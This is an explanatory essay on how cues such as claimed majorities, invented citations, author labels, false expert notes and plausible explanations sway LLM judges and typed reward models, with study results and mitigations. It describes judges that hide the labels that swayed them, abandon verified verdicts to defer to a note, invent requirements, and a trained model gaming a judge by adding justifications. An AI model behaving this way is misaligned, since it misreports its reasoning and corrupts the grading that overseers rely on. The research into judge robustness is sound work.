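These figures probably exaggerate the effect of tone alone. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent. One angry rewrite includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" before adding up the price of two cars. A careful person might well prefer a slightly rambling answer to that. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of tone would require rewrites that keep clarity constant.

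### Do cues mainly tip close calls?

A cue with a fixed weight has the most effect on evenly balanced questions, as rhetoric did in the detective debates, so it should mainly flip close verdicts. For example, a cue that subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds lowers a probability of 60 per cent to 40, which flips the verdict, but lowers a probability of 90 per cent only to 80.

Typed models make this easy to test because they return probabilities. In most of the tests, cues flipped 30 per cent of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those given with a probability above 0.9. The odds of a flip roughly halved with each additional 0.1 of probability.

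This fits the prediction that cues decide more verdicts when the evidence is ambiguous. It does not show that the cue changed how the models interpreted the content, which is the bias hypothesis, because giving the cue a fixed weight produces the same pattern.

Two changes to the better answer also flipped verdicts given with more than 0.9 confidence. An emotional tone flipped about half of them, and an invented citation flipped 14 per cent. To flip a verdict given with 0.9 confidence, a cue has to change the log-odds by at least 2.2. An effect that large suggests that the rewrite changed the model's assessment of the answer itself. The rewrite may have biased that assessment, or it may have made the answer worse.

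Developers can use these probabilities to set something like a sufficiency threshold. A typed model judges every pair, and a slower judge takes over when the probability is too low. Subramanian tried this on LLMBar, another set of answer pairs. Passing 17 per cent of the pairs to Claude Opus 5.5 gave 91.7 per cent accuracy, the same as using Opus for all of them. On JudgeBench, where correctness is harder to check, passing on 60 per cent gave 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.4 per cent for Opus alone. The method has the same weakness as a person's threshold. If tone or a citation leads the typed model to a confident wrong verdict, the pair never reaches the slower judge.

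A cue can also shift a judge's probability without changing its verdict. With order, claimed majorities, tone and citations, the median typed model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 per cent of prompts while the verdict stayed the same. A developer who uses the probability as a training reward would pass that shift on to the model being trained.

### When a citation counts against an answer

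The typed models were mostly less likely to choose an answer when it had a citation, whereas a reader who trusts experts should be more inclined to believe it. The median model's accuracy fell from 66 to 41 per cent when the better answer had an invented citation, and rose from 66 to 81 per cent when the worse answer had one. The 2026 LLM judges reacted more strongly. Their median accuracy fell from 67 to 31 per cent in the first case and rose to 89 per cent in the second. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge in the study, favoured answers with citations.

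These judges became more accurate because they avoided the citation, which happened to be in the worse answer, not because they had become better at comparing answers. A benchmark that puts invented citations only in worse answers would therefore reward a judge that penalizes all citations.

Some of the citations were absurd, including one that attributed a remark about the last step in a bird's development to Nelson Mandela. A judge that marks an answer down for this may be weighing evidence that the answer is unreliable, which would be central-route processing. Or it may have learned a simple rule that citations in chatbot answers are suspicious. Repeating the experiment with real, relevant citations would help distinguish these explanations, because only a judge using the simple rule would still mark the answer down.

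### The same prompts affect both kinds of judge

If writing an explanation protected LLM judges from cues, some altered prompts should flip the typed models' verdicts but not the LLM judges'. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how likely each altered prompt was to flip the verdicts of each kind of judge. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95 across the eleven tests in which the verdict should not change.

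The judges often did not flip together. When one typed model flipped, a given 2026 LLM judge flipped 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the typed model did not. Another typed model flipped at almost the same rates, 26 and 10 per cent. For order and claimed majorities, however, typed models shared noticeably more flips with each other than with the LLM judges.

So the two kinds of judge seem to find much the same prompts difficult. One reason may be shared origins, since five of the typed models are fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen LLMs. Another possible reason is that some rewrites changed the quality of an answer, in which case a good judge should change its verdict. Human verdicts on the same prompts would show how often that happened.

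### One judge with and without a thinking step

Comparing a typed model with an LLM judge changes several things besides the amount of computation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of computation. It used small Qwen 3 models that can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first, so the same model served as both the fast and the slow judge. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter version gave consistent verdicts when the researchers changed something irrelevant.

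| Change to the prompt | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% | 9.6 |
| Answers in the opposite order | 83.4% | 91.3% | 7.9 |
| Demographic identity of one assistant | 87.8% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Claimed majority | 86.6% | 91.8% | 5.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% | 4.6 |
| Author named as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% | 2.0 |

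Thinking helped with every type of bias, but part of the gain may be unrelated to cues. Jayarao and colleagues did not subtract the verdicts that change when a judge sees the same prompt again. Thinking raised consistency by 4.6 points even when the only change was a sentence on a topic such as an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. If that gain came from thinking making judges steadier in general, it did little more against claimed majorities and nothing more against famous names. The gain for order is more convincing. Padding had the largest gain, but the researchers tested it on a different selection of pairs.

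Accuracy improved most where the model had to work something out. It rose from 77 to 96 per cent on reasoning tasks and from 60 to 79 per cent on difficult chat comparisons, but only from 95 to 96 per cent on ordinary ones. Thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Subramanian found a similar gain on JudgeBench, where thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 65.6 to 84.0 per cent. Kev-4B, a typed model of the same size, scored 66.6 per cent, which suggests that its errors come mainly from its lack of reasoning rather than its size.

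The smallest model that Jayarao and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, also improved on reasoning tasks, from 52 to 70 per cent. On difficult chat comparisons it rose only from 45 to 47 per cent, no better than guessing. Extra time does little for people who lack the ability to use it, and the same seems to be true of this model on those comparisons.

Kraishan tested seven models on decisions instead of comparisons of answers, using 30 management scenarios, each with and without an irrelevant feature such as an arbitrary number. The reasoning models were no less biased than similar non-reasoning models, and their bias did not reliably fall as they wrote more. Telling them to restate the numbers before answering reduced the influence of the arbitrary number in all five relevant scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result was not significant (p = .057). Reasoning may help a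 judge find an error without helping it detect that an irrelevant number has influenced it.

### Labels that the reasons leave out

An LLM judge's explanation can leave out cues that affected its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this by adding false labels to pairs of answers, such as a statement that a human expert had written one of them. GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and never mentioned the labels in its reasons. Yet it chose the first answer 62 per cent of the time when that answer had the expert label and the other came from an "unknown source", and 44 per cent of the time when the labels were reversed.

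*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six LLM judges and more labels. All six favoured answers labelled human over those labelled AI-written, but they mentioned the label in at most 2 per cent of their reasons. Labels describing an author as educated or uneducated had some of the largest effects. On short stories, swapping these labels shifted the rate at which Qwen3-235B chose the first story by 74 percentage points, but the model mentioned the labels only 13 per cent of the time.

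A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its verdicts. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its reasons, although reversing those labels changed its choices by only 3 points. Whether its reasons mentioned a label or left it out was therefore a poor guide to whether the label affected its choices.

The labels had a larger average effect on stories (23 points) than on factual questions (18 points). This fits the XT-100 experiment, in which the source had more influence when the content did not settle the matter. But labels giving the year of writing affected GPT-4o more on factual questions (30 points) than on stories (16 points).

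Both studies asked the judge for its choice before its reason, which matters for interpreting the results because the written reason came too late to influence the verdict. The judges therefore resembled a typed model that adds a justification afterwards, or the raters who defended choices they had never made. The LLM judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues wrote their explanation first. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted that 90 per cent of people supposedly preferred the worse answer, wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy, and chose the better one. A single example is weak evidence, but it shows how writing before the verdict could help a judge disregard a cue.

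### How much is due to computation?

Two of the typed models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B that their developers trained further to return probabilities. Qwen3.8-27B was also one of the LLM judges, so the three can be compared more closely. The table shows their excess in verdicts per 100.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3.8-27B | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
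| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 6 | 26 | 27 |
| Well-known model named as author of the worse answer | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Emotional tone in one answer | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Padding in the better answer | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The typed versions followed claimed majorities much more often but reacted less to tone and padding. If less computation simply made judges more sensitive to cues, the typed versions should have reacted more to tone and padding too.

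The further training and the format of the request could also explain the difference in the effect of claimed majorities. Lukassen and colleagues say their design cannot separate these causes, but another of their results shows that format matters. When they put the question, the answers and the claim about the majority into separate fields, the claim changed 7 per cent of Clef's verdicts, down from 27. Clef still made a single pass over the same words. The change for Perplexity Decider was smaller, from 26 to 20 per cent.

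The evidence therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that less computation leads to more reliance on cues when the cue is answer order, since one model became steadier when it reasoned first. The support is weaker for source cues. Typed models follow claimed majorities more than recent LLM judges do, but adding a thinking step did little to reduce this in the small Qwen model, and changing the format removed most of the effect in Clef. The evidence does not support the claim for tone and citations, which affected judges that wrote explanations at least as easily as typed models.

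A better test would interrupt a single model at different points in its reasoning and record the probability it gives each answer. This would vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the training and format the same. If reasoning reduces reliance on cues, a claim that the majority favors one answer should influence the model less as it writes more, especially on pairs where it can work out which answer is correct.

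## AI judges that examine the evidence and still follow the cue

An LLM judge with tools can run a program instead of working out from the text whether it runs. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether tool access protects a judge from a misleading source cue.

The judges graded the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as moving customer records into a database or fixing a bug. Each judge received a log of what the agent had done and, depending on the task, could check the result by querying the database, opening the files, running code or searching the web. It was told to investigate before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. Automatic checks, which the judges did not see, established the right verdict.

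Four judges each assessed about 980 tasks from five datasets. They judged every task three times, and the majority counted as the verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with a short note in the prompt claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. The note gave no reasons, and it was false whenever the judge's original verdict had been right.

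| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts overturned | Range across datasets | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 36–48% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 6–48% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 12–77% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 3–27% | 33% |

The table pools all the tasks. If each dataset is weighted equally instead, the note overturned an average of 40 per cent of Opus's correct verdicts, the highest rate of the four judges. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, but if a false note accompanied every verdict it had got right, its accuracy would fall to 47 per cent, the lowest of the four.

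Some of these verdicts would have changed even without the expert's note. If a judge is right in 80 per cent of its attempts at a task, the majority of three attempts will still be wrong about one time in ten. Lukassen and colleagues subtracted such chance changes for judges without tools, but Brown and colleagues did not. They also tested a much weaker note, from someone who claimed no expertise and admitted to having barely looked. It flipped 8 per cent of right verdicts, and part of that may be chance. The expert's note flipped 26 per cent, so chance can't explain most of its effect.

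All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, so what they found still influenced their final verdicts. A cue with a fixed weight would produce this pattern if the judges were less sure of their wrong verdicts.

The researchers suggest that the note may matter less when a task is easier to verify, but the evidence is mixed. They point to SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs with tests that a judge can run. The note overturned only 3 per cent of Sonnet's correct verdicts there and 12 per cent of Qwen's, but 37 per cent of Opus's and 36 per cent of GPT-OSS's. Sonnet's low figure may also have another cause, because in that dataset Sonnet was judging its own work.

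Whether the note claimed success or failure mattered more consistently. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. On web research tasks, the rates were 53 per cent for notes claiming failure and 14 per cent for notes claiming success. One unmet requirement is enough to fail a task, so a judge can probably find a reason to agree with a negative note more easily than with a positive one.

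### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's run without the note and sort the failures into three types.

In the most common type, called over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as before, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in the database with the right values. It then gave the agent a failing verdict, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence".

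In hallucination, the judge invents evidence or a requirement to support the note. One agent had to write three different text-editing macros, and the judge found that they met every stated condition. It then marked the work down because two of the macros were trivial, although the task did not rule out trivial macros.

In under-investigation, the judge stops looking once it finds something that fits the note. One agent analysed 12 made-up employees instead of the 300,000 in the real database. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25 per cent complete. With a note claiming success, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables and rated the work 95 per cent complete.

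Over-trust accounted for 67 per cent of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75 per cent of Opus's. The paper names Opus 4.6 in part of this analysis and Opus 4.7 elsewhere. The two open-weight judges' failures were spread more widely over the three types. Three people classified 97 of the flips without seeing the models' labels, and attributed 73 per cent to over-trust, 18 per cent to under-investigation and 9 per cent to hallucination.

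Only a judge that under-investigates resembles the hurried and unmotivated people in the classic experiments. A judge that has checked 200 records and found them correct has already elaborated plenty, and elaborating more would not obviously help.

However, the over-trust category also includes judges that interpreted the same evidence more harshly. One agent, asked to list string instruments on display at the Metropolitan Museum, called one of them a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. Without the note, the judge accepted this in two of three runs. With the note, it looked up the same facts, called the identification incorrect and failed the agent every time. The bias hypothesis describes this kind of reinterpretation in people, and it differs from abandoning a conclusion one still believes. Brown and colleagues do not say how many harmful flips were of each kind,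 so the figures of 67 and 75 per cent probably overstate how often a judge had settled on the right verdict and then abandoned it.

### Does more investigation make it worse?

For the two Claude judges, harmful flips were more common in runs where the judge took more turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and tool use. The correlation was 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. For the open-weight judges, harmful flips were less common in runs with more turns, with correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen. All four correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in whether a verdict flipped.

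These results also do not show that investigating causes flips, because the judges decided how long to investigate. Hard tasks may take more turns and make judges more likely to be swayed by the note. Longer investigations would then coincide with more flips even if investigating helped on every task, just as a rater's slow verdicts can be less accurate because they come from harder questions.

The conflict between the note and the evidence could also cause the extra turns. In the database case, the judge found that the records were correct, noticed that this contradicted the expert and ran further checks. The opposite correlation for the open-weight judges is just as hard to interpret, because a judge that has already accepted the note has little reason to keep looking. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign limits on tool calls and give every judge the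 same tasks with and without the note.

Comparisons between related models give better evidence about reasoning, though not about tools. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, added a false claim of authority to a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. They compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family that does not. The table shows accuracy before and after they added the claim.

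| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% |
| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% |
| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% |

R1 started out far more accurate than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, and it also lost much less accuracy there. The two models started out about equal in history and psychology, and R1 lost as much as V3. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a judge when the judge can use it to work out the answer, which makes its effect more like that of greater ability than of more time.

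In a second pair of models, however, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to reason like R1 lost more accuracy than the original in three of the four subjects. In history, it lost 32 points, compared with 17 for the original. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the exact losses may not apply to current ones. But the results agree with those of Jayarao and colleagues, whose small Qwen judge gave steadier verdicts when it reasoned first but was still susceptible to every cue they tested.

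Signs of reasoning can themselves become a cue. When Wang and colleagues separated two answers with a phrase that imitates a pause for reflection, the reasoning judges they tested chose the later answer more often.

### Explanations that only sound right

A cue can mislead a judge without claiming any authority. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, introduced JUPE, a benchmark for judges that can see images. Each judge received an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer. It had to accept or reject the answer without a reference answer. The researchers used the same 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones throughout and varied only the accompanying explanation. The table shows averages for 14 judges.

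| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic, with no specific content | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Taken from a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

All three kinds of plausible explanation lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by about 13 points. Generic explanations did not, and mismatched ones made the judges reject far more right and wrong answers alike. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between how rhetorical an explanation sounded and how much it misled the judges.

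The effect averaged about 20 points for the open-weight judges, but two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given a plausible explanation.

Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3 to about 56.6 per cent, because the judges also accepted more right answers. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the problem. But a model trained on these verdicts could raise the acceptance of its wrong answers from 58 to 70 per cent just by adding a justification.

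### A lower bar for acceptance

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones from how willing it is to accept answers in general. In the theory, each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness that falls at some point on a scale. The impressions of wrong answers form one bell curve, and those of right answers form another with a higher average. The curves overlap, so no rule avoids every mistake. The judge sets a threshold on the scale and accepts any answer whose impression is above it.

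The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called discriminability, or d′. The position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the centres is called the criterion, or c. A negative c means that the bar is below the midpoint, so the judge leans towards accepting. Both follow from the two rejection rates:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

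c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its centre.

Without an explanation, the average rates give z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With a plain justification, z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.146, so d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The criterion, c, drops by 0.38 standard deviations, while d′, which measures how well the judges tell right from wrong, barely changes.

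Cai and colleagues made the same calculation for each judge and found that, on average, c fell by 0.39 and d′, which measures discrimination, rose by 0.04. The 95 per cent interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to 0.26, which is wide compared with a starting value of 0.54. The drop in c is well established, but a moderate change in discrimination is still possible.

The rejection rates would be the same whether the judges lowered their bar by 0.38 standard deviations or the explanation made every answer, right or wrong, look better by that amount, so this result does not show that the judges became more lenient. Either way, the explanation acts like a fixed bonus for the answer. By contrast, a distracted or hurried person gives argument quality less weight, so d′ should fall.

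Being able to answer the question weakened the effect but did not remove it. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93 per cent correctly by themselves. They rejected 84 per cent of deliberately wrong answers when the answers came with no explanation, and 77 per cent when they came with a persuasive one.

Most of the tests used the lowest reasoning setting available, so they provide little evidence about judges that think for longer. In one follow-up, six open-weight judges reasoned before giving a verdict. A plain justification then raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 when they did not reason. But reasoning also raised their ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation, so wrong answers with a justification were rated higher with reasoning (73) than without it (70).

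### Peripheral cue, biased interpretation or trained deference?

The judges in both studies may have used a shortcut, misread the evidence or done what they were trained to do. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Peripheral cue: the judge applies a rule such as "experts are right" in place of checking | The effect shrinks as the judge checks more |
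| Biased interpretation: the cue changes how the judge reads the evidence | The effect is largest when the evidence is open to interpretation, and disappears if the cue arrives after the judge has assessed it |
| Trained deference: developers train models to act on what the prompt tells them | The effect depends on where the cue appears in the prompt, survives a correct assessment, and weakens if another instruction contradicts it |

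A simple shortcut fits the cases in which the Claude judges investigated too little, but not the far more common cases in which they checked the work properly. The museum case fits biased interpretation, and the database case fits trained deference.

Brown and colleagues also varied the note, using only Sonnet. They gave Sonnet failed work and a list of possible errors to mark, then had it read a note. Sonnet went on to mark 77 per cent of the errors it had left unmarked when the note was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, and 43 per cent when the note was a line in the agent's log. This supports trained deference, since the system prompt has more authority over a model than text the model is inspecting.

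Other results are harder to explain as obedience to the prompt. A note attributed to an expert had an effect of 80 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for one attributed to another LLM judge. If the judge were simply obeying, the source of the note should make no difference. Stating that the errors were present also worked better than telling Sonnet to treat them as present (65 compared with 46 per cent).

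Judges without tools rank sources in a similar way. Marioriyad and colleagues found that they most favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by a human, an AI model and an unknown source. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that endorsements influence judges differently depending on the endorser's level of expertise, even on objective tasks. Judges in the label experiments hardly ever mentioned the source in their reasons, whereas the judge in the database case cited the expert openly. If such open citation is typical, a developer could catch many of these failures by reading the judge's reasons.

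An expert's opinion is also evidence, so some deference may be reasonable. Suppose a judge is right 75 per cent of the time and an expert 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right three times out of four. A judge that has only these accuracy rates to go on should therefore follow the expert. But the judge in the database case had been 99 per cent confident without the note. If that confidence was justified, the odds that it was right were still 11 to 1 after the expert disagreed, and it should have kept its verdict.

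Trained deference explains much less of the JUPE results, because the plain justifications cited no authority and gave no instructions, yet misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. The results don't seem to come from a style cue either, since generic text of the same sort had no such effect. The judges were clearly using the content of the explanations, because mismatched ones made them reject many answers. In the elaboration likelihood model, a plausible explanation is an argument, and a judge that finds it coherent may be following the central route. Its mistake would be to accept the argument's premises without checking them against the image, like the raters who accepted invented quotations. But the explanation may also have changed what the judge took the image to show. Asking judges to describe the image before they see the explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

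### What reduced the effect

Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on Sonnet.

| Safeguard | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to any stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Citing evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

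Making the judge cite evidence hardly helped, as one would expect if the judge already had the right evidence but gave a verdict that contradicted it. The single line of instruction worked best, but the researchers stress that this instruction also removed many useful corrections, only some of which came from better investigation.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how reliable the notes are. If a judge would be right on 75 of 100 tasks without notes, and a note contradicts it every time, it ends up with 69 right verdicts without the instruction (losing 13.5 and gaining 7.5) and 74 with it (losing about 4 and gaining 3). If the notes instead come from the expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, they would contradict the judge on 30 tasks and be right on 22.5 of them. The judge would then end up with about 80 right verdicts without the instruction and 77 with it, if the rates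 in the table still apply. The benefit is also likely to be smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note it had to counter.

Instructions helped less against plausible explanations. Cai and colleagues tested five instructions on ten judges. Without any of these instructions, the judges rejected 40.2 per cent of wrong answers when no explanation was given and 24.4 per cent when a persuasive one was. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the lower rate to 30.4 per cent, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5 per cent. Two warnings about the explanation's influence raised it to only about 25 per cent, and asking for a summary of the explanation did not help.

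Most of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two Gemma models, which each improved by about 22 points. The other eight judges improved by an average of 2 points. The instruction also made judges reject more right answers (14.3 per cent, up from 11.3), so it mainly made them stricter and did little to help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A warning removed most of the effect of an expert's note but almost none of the effect of a plausible explanation. We would expect this if judges follow the note mostly out of deference, which another instruction can cancel, while the explanation changes what they believe about the image. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different judges and tasks.

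None of the five instructions worked as well as leaving the explanation out. A developer can do that when the judge only has to check a final answer, but not when it also has to grade the explanation, as with a mathematical proof.
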